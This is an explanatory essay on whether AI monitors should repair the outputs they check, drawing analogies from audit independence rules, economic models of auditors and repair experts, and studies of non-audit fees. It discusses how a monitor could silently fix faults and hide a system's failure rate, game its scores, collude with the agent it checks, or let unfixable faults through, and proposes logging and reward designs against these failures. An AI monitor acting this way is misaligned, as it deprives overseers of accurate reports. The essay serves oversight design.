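# Should AI Monitors Also Be Allowed to Repair What They Monitor?

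## Monitors that flag and monitors that fix

An AI monitor is a model that checks the outputs or actions of another AI system, or of itself. Developers put monitors between a system and whoever will act on its work. For example, a monitor might read a chatbot's answer before the customer sees it, or a coding agent's patch before the patch enters the product. When it finds a fault, a report-only monitor may flag or block the output but not change it. A repairing monitor may also edit or replace the output.

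Whether a checker should also be allowed to make repairs is an old question in accounting. Audit firms have long sold tax advice, computer systems and other services to the companies they audit, and auditors routinely get errors corrected before outsiders see the accounts. Regulators have written detailed rules on both practices, and researchers have tested how these practices affect audits.

### One faulty patch, two monitors

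Suppose a coding agent has to add a search box to a shop's website. Its patch works but pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command, so an attacker can type a command instead of a search term and read the customer records.

A report-only monitor reads the patch, finds the hole and returns a verdict. If its permissions allow, it also blocks the patch from going live and sends the case to an engineer. The engineer or the agent then writes the fix. The faulty patch and the verdict stay on file, and at least one person knows about them. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) formally defines this kind of monitor as a program that computes a value, such as "satisfied", "violated" or neither yet, from the sequence of a system's inputs and outputs so far. The paper's monitor stores a "witness" with each verdict, which is a trace of the steps, inputs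 and outputs behind it. An engineer can use the witness to find which rule the system broke and where.

A repairing monitor also starts by scoring the patch and finding the score too low. It then rewrites the database command so that the database treats the visitor's text as text and never as an instruction. It scores the new version and repeats the process until the score is high enough to release the patch. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) built this loop in *RAIL Guard*, and their version keeps a history of its rounds. The shop receives a sound patch, but because a successful repair doesn't stop work as a block does, people learn that the agent first wrote a dangerous patch only if the designers kept such a log and somebody reads it.

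Alamdari and colleagues define this case too. Their "intervening monitor" takes the current input and the system's proposed output, and may change either as long as the predicted chance of a violation does not rise. The definition does not require the monitor to keep the original output, and the monitor's own prediction determines whether a change counts as an improvement.

They also list several interventions, which differ in the system that writes the replacement. The monitor can reject an output and draw another from the same system, or add a reminder of the rule to the system's prompt. In both cases, the original system still writes the replacement. The monitor can also give the task to a different, safer model.

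Repair also splits one number into two. The base failure rate is the share of outputs that are faulty before any monitor has touched them. The residual failure rate is the share still faulty after monitoring and repair. Say the agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 80 have a security hole, and the monitor catches 60 of the 80 and properly fixes 50. The base failure rate is 8% and the residual failure rate is 3%. In general, if *b* is the base failure rate, *d* the share of faults the monitor catches and *s* the share of caught faults it fixes, the residual failure rate is

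*r* = *b* × (1 − *d* × *s*),

leaving aside any sound patches that a rewrite breaks. A much worse agent, with holes in 30% of its patches, also ends at 3% if its monitor catches and fixes nine faults in ten. A customer who sees only the released patches cannot tell the two agents apart. The difference appears when the monitor is switched off, or when the agent starts making a kind of mistake that the monitor does not recognise.

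Report-only monitors do not measure the base failure rate exactly either. In the example, the monitor correctly flags 60 of 80 faults, and false alarms would raise the count. Engineers can correct for these errors by checking a sample of outputs by hand. They can do the same with a repairing monitor if it saved the original outputs and its first scores. Repair makes this information easy to discard but does not have to destroy it.

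### How a financial audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor tests them and publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. *AS 1000* (2024), the general standard for audits of US listed companies from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, makes managers responsible for the accounts, including their preparation, and the auditor responsible for the opinion. The auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud that would matter to an investor.

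Suppose the managers have recorded a £2 million January sale in December's accounts. The auditor finds the error and adds it to a running list of all but the clearly trivial errors. PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), the standard on evaluating audit results, also requires the auditor to estimate the total error in the accounts it has tested, projecting from samples where it used them. The auditor may not assume that any one error is isolated.

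*International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), from the British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), then requires the auditor to tell managers promptly about every error on the list and ask them to correct it. If they agree, they change the books and the auditor checks the result. Accountants call a correction that the auditor requires before publication an audit adjustment. If the managers refuse, the auditor must find out why, inform the board, ask again, and decide whether the remaining errors are material. The PCAOB warns auditors about managers who correct selectively, for instance by accepting changes that raise reported earnings and declining those that lower them.

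The FRC requires auditors to record in their working papers every error on the list and whether the managers corrected it. The published opinion, however, is about the final accounts, so an investor who reads a clean opinion learns that those accounts are fair but learns little about the draft. In monitoring terms, the opinion concerns the failures that remain after repair.

US rules partly make up for this. In some audits, the auditor also gives an opinion on the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the accounts. The PCAOB counts errors the auditor detected as evidence for that opinion. A company can therefore publish correct accounts and still fail on its controls because the auditor found a material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error through.

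### Other services and independence

Non-audit services are everything an audit firm sells besides the audit, such as tax advice, valuations, computer system design and the recruitment of senior managers. As these services grew, audit fell from 70% of revenue at the largest US accounting firms in 1977 to 30% in 2000, according to a review of the debate by Gwilliam, Teng and Marnet (2014), *How does joint provision of audit and non-audit services affect audit quality*. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most non-audit services to their audit clients.

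Regulators were worried about auditor independence, which means both an auditor's willingness to report the errors it finds and outsiders' belief that it will. The code of ethics of ICAEW (2026), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes independence of mind as the ability to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's judgement had suffered. The PCAOB also requires independence "in fact and in appearance". A scrupulous firm with an enormous consulting contract may have the first without the second, because outsiders may doubt that it reports everything it finds even when it does.

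Fees for other services can threaten an auditor's independence. Gwilliam and colleagues cite a February 2001 meeting at which the audit firm Andersen discussed its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed later that year. Enron was paying Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and the participants considered how the total might rise to $100 million. Gwilliam and colleagues suspect that closeness to managers does more harm than the fees. A consultant works for the managers, so an auditor who also consults may come to see the company as they do, although the audit report goes to the shareholders.

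Another risk is the self-review threat, where a checker judges its own earlier work too kindly. Under ICAEW's two-part test, a service poses this threat if its results might enter the accounts or the controls behind them, and the audit team might then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. If both conditions are met and the client is a public-interest entity, such as a listed company or a bank, the firm is barred from providing the service because, under the code, no safeguard can reduce the threat enough.

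A British case shows how ordinary the failure can look. An accountant at ERF, a truck manufacturer, falsified the company's returns for VAT, a sales tax, for years to obtain repayments. According to Gwilliam and colleagues, the audit firm Ernst & Young introduced two of its VAT specialists to the company during the 1998 audit, apparently to advertise its other services. The specialists noticed the pattern of repayments but did not think it unusual. The auditors did little or no work on the VAT figure because they believed the specialists had covered it. This could have happened without anyone trying to protect a fee, because the auditors trusted colleagues in the same firm. It is only one case, and the review acknowledges that evidence on how often such failures happen is very limited.

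### Two comparisons in one

Comparing repairing monitors to auditors leads to wrong conclusions if it confuses the extra services auditors sell with the corrections they propose during an audit. Selling a client a tax scheme is extra work for extra pay, whereas asking the client to move a £2 million sale from December to January is part of the audit. ICAEW's code bans services that might create a self-review threat, but makes an exception for advice on matters that arise during the audit, such as "proposing adjusting journal entries". The client's managers still make the entries and remain responsible for the accounts.

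Like an auditor who asks for a correction, a repairing monitor deals with faults it has just found, before release. But it also writes the correction itself and then evaluates it. This is like an auditor keeping the client's books, which ICAEW forbids for public-interest clients. The rewritten patch also meets both parts of the self-review test, since it becomes part of the product and the monitor that wrote it scores it. A monitor that sends the patch back with comments for the agent to rewrite is much closer to ordinary audit practice.

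Different accounting studies therefore apply to different monitors. Findings about fees apply only where something rewards the monitor for making repairs, such as its training or its vendor's contract. Findings about people who check their own work matter most where the same model rewrites an output and scores it again. Studies of audit adjustments are relevant to what outsiders can learn about a system when someone else keeps correcting its faults.

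### The dispute over repair

One argument for allowing repair is that if a monitor can only block, its user is left with nothing or with another attempt from scratch, and a fault the monitor could have fixed in seconds has to wait for a person. In accounting, supporters of joint services also argue that a checker who has worked inside the client's business understands it better and so checks it better.

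The case against letting monitors make repairs is that a monitor that writes a fix is no longer impartial about whether the fix is good. Repairs also hide problems that would make the system's operators retrain, restrict or withdraw it.

Four questions separate the two sides, and the evidence from auditing and from AI can speak to each of them:

1. Does repair make the checker lenient? A monitor might pass its own rewrite too easily. It might also let through an original fault that it would struggle to fix.
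2. Does repair hide the base failure rate? This can happen with a perfectly strict and candid monitor, if people see only what it releases.
3. Does repair discourage reporting? Here the monitor has found the fault and has some reason to mend it quietly, for example because its training rewarded smooth delivery and penalised interruptions.
4. Does repair improve detection? Accountants use the term knowledge spillover for what a checker learns from other work for the client and can use in checking. Spillover is plausible but far from automatic. Andersen's consulting work gave it detailed knowledge of the transactions that Enron used to manipulate its accounts, and Gwilliam and colleagues observe that this did not lead to a better audit.

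Many accounting studies combine these questions by examining audit quality, the chance that an auditor both finds an existing error and has it corrected or reported. Researchers can't observe that chance directly, so they rely on proxies. Other work for the client could also make an auditor more likely to find errors but less likely to act on them. If a study reports no change in audit quality, the other work may have had no effect on either step, or it may have improved one and worsened the other by about the same amount.

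## What economic theory predicts when the checker also does the fixing

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled how an auditor who has found an error decides whether to report it. Their models compare what the auditor gains or loses from each choice. A separate line of theory covers mechanics, doctors and other experts who sell the repairs or treatments they recommend. An AI monitor earns no fees and owns nothing, so the conclusions of these models apply to it only where its training or use gives it incentives similar to financial ones.

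### Profit from a client who might leave

The best-known model of why an auditor might stay silent comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*. As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, the model starts from a learning curve. A company's first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the business. Audit firms competing for a new client therefore bid the first year's fee below that year's cost, a practice called low balling. The winner recovers its loss in later years, when fees exceed costs. Economists call this later surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor forfeits it if the client leaves early, so managers who dislike an honest report can pressure the auditor by threatening to switch to another firm.

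The auditor's other clients, by contrast, give it a reason to stay independent. If the auditor is caught keeping quiet to please one client, the others may leave too. The future profits it expects from them therefore act as a "collateral bond", like a deposit it would lose if exposed. A large firm has more to lose, so DeAngelo concluded that large firms have more reason to be independent.

A simplified version, which is an illustration and not DeAngelo's own algebra, shows how the two forces balance. Suppose an auditor has *N* clients, each worth the same future profit. If it reports an error, it certainly loses that client. If it stays silent it keeps the client, but with probability *p* outsiders find out and every client leaves. Reporting leaves it with *N* − 1 clients and silence with (1 − *p*) × *N* on average, so silence pays when

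*N* < 1/*p*.

Suppose an auditor who reports an error loses that client, while one who stays silent has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing every client. An auditor with fewer than five clients then does better by staying silent. An auditor with 20 clients does better by reporting, since it keeps 19 clients instead of an average of 16. But if the client with the error also buys consulting worth as much future profit as four ordinary audits, silence is worth 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 audits, slightly more than the 19 from reporting. This is the usual worry about non-audit services, that the extra income gives the auditor a reason to stay silent.

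Simunic and Stein called DeAngelo's argument "mechanistic" and pointed out that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. They also questioned a second paper from the same year, in which DeAngelo extended the argument to audit quality. The bond gives an auditor a reason to report what it finds, but Simunic and Stein thought its link to the chance of finding anything was very vague.

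The size of the bond also depends on whose losses count. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, measured clients by their sales. No client of the five biggest audit firms made up as much as 0.2% of the sales its firm audited nationally, but the average client made up about 8% of the sales audited by its local office. An office that lost one client could also lose staff, and its partners could earn less. They therefore tested whether offices were lenient towards their biggest clients, using data on 2,439 US companies that had lost money or run down cash in 1996. The auditor of such a company may have to publish a "going concern" warning that there is substantial doubt the company will survive another year.

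They found that clients that were large for their office were more likely to get the warning, which is the opposite of leniency. They argue that a botched audit of a large company exposes the auditor to larger lawsuits and more damage to its reputation. A claim for a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. The study covers a single year, before Enron's collapse, and measures client size, not consulting fees. Francis, whose professorship carried the name of the audit firm KPMG, sent it to the US securities regulator while the regulator was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. The study still shows that either of DeAngelo's two forces can outweigh the other, and that the threat of liability may decide which one does.

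### What replaces the fee

A monitor has no future profits to protect, but training can still push it towards silence. Developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If delivering work smoothly scores higher than interrupting it to report a problem, training will favour quiet repair. Unlike DeAngelo's auditor, who looks ahead to next year's fees, a trained monitor need not look ahead, because past scores are enough to form the habit. Whether training also makes models pursue reward as a goal is an empirical question.

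A developer's choice of which monitor to keep more closely resembles a client's threat to leave. Suppose a developer tries two monitors for a month and drops the one that raised more alarms. The remaining monitor may be more accurate or just more lenient. Repeated choices like this could select for leniency even if no monitor's training had rewarded it.

DeAngelo's managers want to keep errors from shareholders, but a developer who runs a monitor on its own coding agent usually wants to know about any flaws. The conflict of interest returns when the monitor's results also go to someone else, such as a customer, a regulator or the executive who decides whether to launch the product.

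False alarms give a monitor another reason to fix problems without reporting them. Every report takes an engineer's time, so developers have good reason to penalise false ones. A needless silent edit, however, may do no harm that anyone notices. If training penalises false alarms but ignores needless edits, silent repair becomes the safer choice whenever the monitor is unsure.

Fees reappear if a company sells the monitor. The vendor decides how to train it, may fear losing a big customer who dislikes the results, and risks losing its other customers if they learn that the monitor failed to report a problem. DeAngelo's argument applies to such a vendor almost unchanged. An in-house team that monitors a single product has no other clients to lose, so *N* is 1 in the formula. If reporting a problem would make the team lose its role, the team gains by staying silent unless exposure is certain.

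Liability and personal reputation restrain an audit partner, who can lose money in court and the trust of other clients. A model has no assets or career to lose, so these restraints can work only through its developer and vendor, who have both. A penalty in training works differently, by changing the model's later behaviour without taking away anything it owned.

### What a fixer learns

The main theoretical argument for letting a checker do other work is knowledge spillover. Simunic (1984), in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, applied this idea to audit firms that also consult. A consultant who has redesigned a client's stock system knows where the stock records are likely to go wrong and can tell the auditors. Friedman and Mahieux, in *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services*, cite this sharing of knowledge between staff as one reason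 to expect better audits from firms that sell both services. Researchers have since looked for evidence of the spillover in the fees companies pay, with conflicting results.

Knowledge from an audit firm's other services can help the audit only if it reaches the auditors. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, which the American accountants' professional body set up after a run of audit failures, saw no need to ban those services. According to Gwilliam and colleagues, it recommended instead that firms adopt procedures for passing what they learn from that work to the partner in charge of the audit.

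Spillovers can also make DeAngelo's problem worse. If consulting makes the audit cheaper and the auditor keeps part of the saving, that client becomes more profitable, and the auditor has more to lose if the client leaves. If detection then rises from 75% to 85% but the share of found errors that the auditor reports falls from 100% to 88%, the share of all errors that get reported stays at about 75%.

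A repairing monitor might learn in a similar way. To fix the unsafe search box, it has to trace where the visitor's text goes, and it may find a second security hole along the way. This spillover needs no special arrangement within one task. But if the developer wipes the monitor's context after every patch, the lesson reaches later tasks only if something else preserves it, such as further training or notes that the monitor reads at the start of each session.

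Unlike an auditor, who cannot forget a client on request, an AI monitor can have its context wiped. This removes the learning curve that DeAngelo's model depends on. A monitor that starts afresh every time does not become more valuable with experience, so the developer loses nothing by replacing it. Wiping the context may also help with self-review, since a monitor that reads a patch in a new session has no record of having written it. A developer who keeps the context to gain the spillover gives up that protection.

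Competition is another reason to expect other services to affect audits. *An Economic Analysis of Audit and Nonaudit Services* (2006) models a few large firms that compete in both auditing and consulting, so that rivalry in one market changes behaviour in the other. In Friedman and Mahieux's model, such competition affects how much auditors invest in audit quality, even without any loss of independence or transfer of knowledge. Vendors that sell detection and repair together could face similar pressure. Customers can see a repair, but they can't easily see a fault the monitor missed. If they choose vendors by the quality of their repairs, vendors will have reason to spend their research budgets on repair and neglect detection.

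### When the checker and the checked gain together

Antle's papers of 1982 and 1984 treat the auditor as another agent with its own interests. The owner of a company hires a manager to run it and an auditor to check the manager. The owner therefore has to give the auditor a reason to report honestly and make sure the auditor and manager do not profit from colluding against the owner.

The manager might make a side payment to the auditor in return for a false report. Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, call this problem "the essence of the concern for auditor independence". In their model, low balling, the practice that creates the danger in DeAngelo's account, is an efficient way to deal with the problem when combined with legal liability. This remedy depends on somebody being able to hold the auditor liable.

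*Maintaining Auditor Independence* offers another solution to Antle's problem, a simple mechanism that prevents collusion under two conditions. The manager and auditor must each avoid any action that would leave them worse off whatever the other did, and each must expect the other to do the same. The owner's profits then come arbitrarily close to those under the best contract in which the manager and auditor act separately. The paper argues on this basis that institutions such as courts can keep auditors independent in practice.

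A developer can accidentally give a coding agent and its monitor the kind of common interest that a bribe would create, even though the agent can't pay the monitor. Suppose both models earn reward when a working patch ships and lose reward when work stops. Neither then gains if the monitor reports a problem. Rewarding the two models separately would remove this particular shared interest.

Developers can run the same model as both agent and monitor, which has no parallel among auditors and managers. Two people who want to collude must reach an understanding, and each must worry that the other will talk. Two copies of one model tend to respond alike to similar inputs, so both could favour staying silent about a problem without exchanging a message. They are also likely to overlook the same faults. A mechanism that relies on two agents having separate interests is therefore less reliable when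 both have had the same training.

### Experts who sell the cure

Antle's auditor only reports. A repairing monitor is more like a garage, because it also decides what repair an output needs and carries it out. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses what economists call credence goods, which are goods or services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

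In one model, a car has either a minor or a major fault. A cheap treatment cures only the minor fault, and an expensive one cures both. Afterwards the customer knows only whether the car runs. If the mechanic replaced the engine when an adjustment would have fixed it, the car runs and the customer is satisfied.

A dishonest expert can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or do the small job and bill for the large one (overcharging). The most profitable choice depends on what the customer can check and on each job's markup, the gap between its price and its cost. If the customer cannot see the work, overcharging beats overtreatment because the mechanic can bill for an engine without buying one. If the customer can verify the work, the mechanic recommends the job with the higher markup to everyone. Some customers then get needless repairs if that is the large job, or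 repairs that won't fix their cars if it is the small one. With equal markups, the mechanic earns the same either way, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert is honest.

Suppose the small job costs £50 to do, the large job costs £500, and 70% of cars have the minor fault. If every car gets the large job, the average waste is 0.7 × £450 = £315 per car.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers can work out an expert's incentives from the posted prices, so experts do best by posting prices that keep them honest. This result requires that customers are alike, that they stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, and that they can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable if it was insufficient. These conditions often fail outside the model. The paper cites a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were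 unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in health as well as knowledge, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of overtreatment.

A monitor can cheat in each of these ways. It undertreats when it makes a shallow edit that gets the patch past the tests but leaves the flaw in place. It overtreats when it rewrites a patch that was already sound. It overcharges when it reports a serious flaw but makes only a trivial edit. If a monitor scored a patch before and after rewriting it and were rewarded for the increase, it would have reason to overcharge, because scoring the first version too harshly would make the increase larger. The equivalent of equal markups is to give the monitor the same reward, after accounting for effort, for correctly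 passing a sound patch as for correctly fixing a bad one.

Needless repair also distorts the record, but unlike silent repair, which hides failures, it makes a system look worse than it is. If the monitor fixes all 80 faulty patches in the earlier example of 1,000 but also rewrites 50 sound ones, an engineer who counts repairs would put the agent's failure rate before repair at 13% when it is really 8%.

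Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and the customer may be able to see whether it was broken. A saved copy of the original output can serve the same purpose. The advice works only if the customer can tell that the part came from their own car and knows an oil filter from an air filter. Similarly, logging software can show where a patch came from, but someone still has to be able to judge it.

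Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment. Doctors in many places do not sell the drugs they prescribe, so they gain nothing by prescribing more. The drawback is repeated work. Darby and Karni, the economists who introduced the concept of credence goods in 1973, noted that it is easier to fix a transmission while it is already open than to close it up and go elsewhere. In one version of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, where customers can't see the work but can hold the expert to the result, some garages specialise in small jobs and send the large ones away. This happens only if a second diagnosis costs less than the difference in cost between the treatments times the share of minor faults, which is £315 in the example above.

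For an AI monitor, a second diagnosis means having another model read the same patch, which usually costs little compared with an engineer's time. Avoiding repeated work is therefore a weaker reason to combine checking and fixing for AI monitors than for car mechanics. The second model should differ from the first, because a copy may only repeat the first diagnosis.

### Putting a price on reports

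In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, when customers cannot see the work but the mechanic must return a working car, the mechanic charges one fixed price whatever the fault and does the cheapest repair that works. The customer is well served but cannot tell from the bill what was wrong. A monitor rewarded only for the final output is in much the same position as the mechanic.

In this illustration with invented numbers, training has produced a monitor that always takes the action with the highest reward. The monitor earns 1 when the final output is right, but filing a report reduces its reward by *k* = 0.05, which represents extra effort and the risk of a penalty for a false alarm. A silent repair therefore earns 1 and a reported repair earns 0.95, so the monitor never reports. The same is true for any *k* above zero. The developer can therefore record a failure rate of zero even when the monitor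 is excellent at finding and fixing faults.

The developer could reward the monitor for each report. If *r* now stands for that reward and *r* = 0.10, a reported repair earns 1.05, which is more than the monitor earns by staying silent. But reporting an invented fault in a sound output also earns more than staying silent, so a monitor that maximizes its reward will report a fault in all 1,000 patches, including the 920 that had none.

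Checks can discourage false reports. Suppose people check 2% of reports and fine the monitor for each false one they find, but let it keep the 0.10. A false report gains 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the fine must exceed 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, or two and a half times the reward for a correct output. If a failed check also cancelled the 0.10, the fine would have to exceed 2.4. The table shows the average reward for each action, with a fine of 3 in the last column.

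| Action | No pay for reports | 0.10 per report | 0.10 per report, 2% checked, fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mend a fault silently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mend a fault and report it | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Pass a sound output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pass a sound output and invent a fault | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

A much larger fine would discourage honest reports, because monitors are often unsure. With a fine of 5, a monitor does better by reporting only if the fault is more likely to be real than not. With a fine of 25, it must be more than 90% sure. An engineer would probably want to hear about a security hole that is 60% likely to be real, but at that fine the monitor would do better to edit the patch and keep quiet.

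The same reward can make a monitor lenient towards faults it cannot fix. If it blocks an output with such a fault, nothing correct ships and it earns 0. If the grader of the final output misses 30% of these faults, the monitor earns 0.3 on average by letting one through. Rewarding reports does not make up this difference unless the reward is large, so the developer has to reward correct blocks directly.

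With complete logs, the developer can discourage silent repairs more cheaply by fining the monitor for each change it fails to report, instead of paying for reports. An auditor writes its own working papers, but software can save every original output and every change without the monitor's help. A program can then compare all the originals with the released versions and find every silent repair, so a fine just above 0.05 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Inventing a fault still costs the monitor 0.05 and gains it nothing. The comparison shows only that the monitor changed something, so it does not replace checking a sample by hand.

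## Company records: other services and audit quality

The economic models predict effects in both directions. To find out which is larger in practice, researchers compare companies that buy many other services from their auditors with companies that buy few.

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 studies of this kind from 1985 to 2022. Only five date from before 2000, because most countries then let companies keep the fees private. The United States has required listed companies to publish them since February 2001, and most of the evidence comes from there and from other English-speaking countries.

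### How the studies measure quality

Most of the studies fit an equation like this one to a large sample of companies:

*Q* = *α* + *β* × *F* + *γ* × *X* + error.

*Q* is a proxy for the quality of a company's audit in a given year. *F* is usually the share of the company's payments to its auditor that went on other services, so a company that pays £1 million for the audit and £1 million for tax advice has an *F* of 0.5. *X* stands for other features, such as size, debt and recent losses, that might affect *Q* whoever the auditor was. *β* estimates how much measured quality differs between companies that are alike in *X* but not in *F*. If *β* is reliably negative, higher fees for other services go with worse measured quality. If researchers cannot distinguish *β* from zero, the result is null.

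The most common proxy is unusual accruals. Accruals are the gap between a company's profit and the cash it took in. They are a normal part of accounting, since a December sale counts towards December's profit even if the customer pays in February. Researchers predict a company's accruals from the pattern in its industry and treat the rest as a sign that managers manipulated the figures. For example, a company that made a profit of £10 million and took in £7 million in cash has accruals of £3 million. If researchers predicted £2 million, the unusual part is £1 million.

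That £1 million might be sales that managers booked early to inflate profit, or it might come from long contracts that pay late or from a company growing faster than its rivals. Another problem, raised by Duh, Lee and Hua (2007) in *Non-audit service and auditor independence*, is that managers and auditors produce the published accounts jointly. Clean accounts may therefore come from honest managers with a careless auditor. In monitoring terms, researchers see something like the residual failure rate and have to guess how much of it is due to the checker.

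A related proxy is whether a company's profit exactly meets stock market analysts' forecast or beats it by a penny. Too many narrow successes suggest that managers adjusted the figures and auditors let them. But a company can also reach the forecast by selling more, or by cutting its research budget in the last month of the year, and an auditor cannot stop either.

Restatements are more direct evidence. A company restates its accounts when it corrects an error in figures it has already published, so the auditor must have approved accounts that were wrong. Quick and colleagues cite a survey in which auditors and investors rated restatements the best public sign of a poor audit. But restatements are rare and happen only if somebody finds the error.

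Researchers also study the going-concern warnings that auditors give to companies that may not survive the year. They usually test whether, among companies in financial trouble, those that paid their auditors more for other services got fewer warnings. Fewer warnings may mean that the auditors were lenient, or that the other services helped some companies recover, in which case a warning would have been wrong. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found fewer warnings among Australian companies that paid higher fees for other services, but this fits either explanation until researchers also check how accurate the warnings were. Many studies count only the companies that failed without a warning, although warning a company that survives is also a mistake.

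The last group of proxies measures what outsiders believe. If investors trust a company's accounts, its share price should move a good deal when profits are higher or lower than expected. Researchers call the size of this movement the earnings response coefficient, and a smaller one suggests that investors trust the figures less. Other researchers look at interest rates on the company's debt or at shareholders' votes on whether to keep the auditor. These measures can show whether auditors appear independent, but they provide no direct evidence about the audit itself. The effect of fees on share prices is also hard to isolate because prices respond to so much other news.

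### The dispute over the first US figures

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first fee data that US companies published. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the sample was 3,074 nonfinancial companies that filed between February and June 2001. More than 95% of them bought other services from their auditor, while the US securities regulator had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients did. Those services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

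Companies that paid higher fees for other services had larger unusual accruals. They were also less likely to fall just short of analysts' forecasts and more likely to meet them or beat them by a cent. A typical company's chance of such a narrow success was 8% higher in the highest quarter of fee ratios than in the lowest. Companies that paid higher fees for the audit itself had smaller accruals and fewer narrow successes. Frankel and colleagues found no link between other services and slightly beating the previous year's profit. Nelson attributed this to investors at the time caring more about forecasts.

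The drafters of the 2002 US ban on most of these services relied on this study. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged the study in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, using a sample of almost the same size. A company that is doing unusually well or badly tends to have unusual accruals whatever its auditor does, so they adjusted the accruals for performance. They then found no link between fees and accruals that raised profits, the kind managers would normally press an auditor to accept, though a link with accruals that lowered profits remained. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts.

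Chung and Kallapur measured each client's fees as a share of the audit firm's revenue instead of using the fee ratio. A fee ratio of 0.5 might mean £50,000 or £5 million of consulting, and the smaller sum is unlikely to tempt a large audit firm. They found no link between their measure and accruals.

Larcker and Richardson used both kinds of measure on more than 5,000 company-years from 2000 and 2001. A higher fee ratio was weakly linked to larger unusual accruals. But when a client mattered more to its audit firm's revenue, its unusual accruals were smaller, as if auditors were more careful with the clients whose failure would hurt them most. Reynolds and Francis had found the same pattern in going-concern warnings. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Larcker and Richardson found a positive link between other fees and unusual accounting in 8.5% of their cases,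 mostly small companies with few institutional investors and a large share of stock held by insiders. Other services may therefore do harm mainly where few others are watching the managers.

Going-concern warnings avoid the problems with accruals because the auditor decides whether to issue one. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied 1,158 US companies in financial distress. They found no link between warnings and fees, whether for other services, for the audit or in total. They thought auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an unhappy client. Later studies mostly support this finding. Of the 19 going-concern studies in the review by Quick and colleagues, four found fewer warnings where fees for other services were higher, ten found no link, and five found that the result depended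 on factors such as the type of service or the auditor's experience.

One of those five, *Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008), separated auditors who specialise in the client's industry from those who do not. Companies that paid specialists higher fees for other services received more going-concern warnings and missed more forecasts, both signs of a stricter auditor. Specialists have a larger reputation to protect in the industry and are better placed to use what they learn from other work. A study that pools them with other auditors could easily find an average effect near zero.

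Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared auditors' fees by type of service at companies that restated accounts from 1995 to 2000 and at similar companies that did not. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors restated less often, while those that bought more unclassified services restated more often. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit (the company's own checking of its books and controls) had no significant link with restatements, although the 2002 law banned auditors from selling either service to their audit clients.

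### Combining the results

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (Habib, 2012) is a meta-analysis of 42 studies with about 89,000 observations in total. Habib converted each result into a correlation, where 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a positive value means that higher fees went with worse quality. The average correlation was 0.02 for the share of fees that came from other services. This is statistically distinguishable from zero because the sample is so large, but it means that fees account for about 0.04% of the variation in measured quality. For total fees, the average was 0.009, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

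The table gives the average for each group of proxies.

| Proxy | Studies | Average correlation with worse quality | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual accruals | 14 | 0.010 | No |
| Audit opinions and votes on the auditor | 14 | 0.033 | Yes |
| Slowness to report bad news in the accounts | 3 | −0.027 | Yes, in the auditor's favour |
| Restatements | 3 | −0.03 | No |
| Investor reactions | 8 | 0.034 | Yes |

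Habib describes the result for accruals as significant, but his own margin of error includes zero. In the second row, three of the 14 studies concern shareholders' votes on the auditor, which measure trust rather than the auditor's decisions. Those three have some of the largest correlations in the analysis, up to 0.45. Without them, the same weighting gives an average of about 0.019 for the row. So the clearest evidence of harm comes from what investors and shareholders think.

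Habib attributes the low overall correlation to the variety of proxies. His figures only partly support this, since the choice of proxy explains about 14% of the variation in results. Even among studies that use the same proxy, results vary more than chance would explain.

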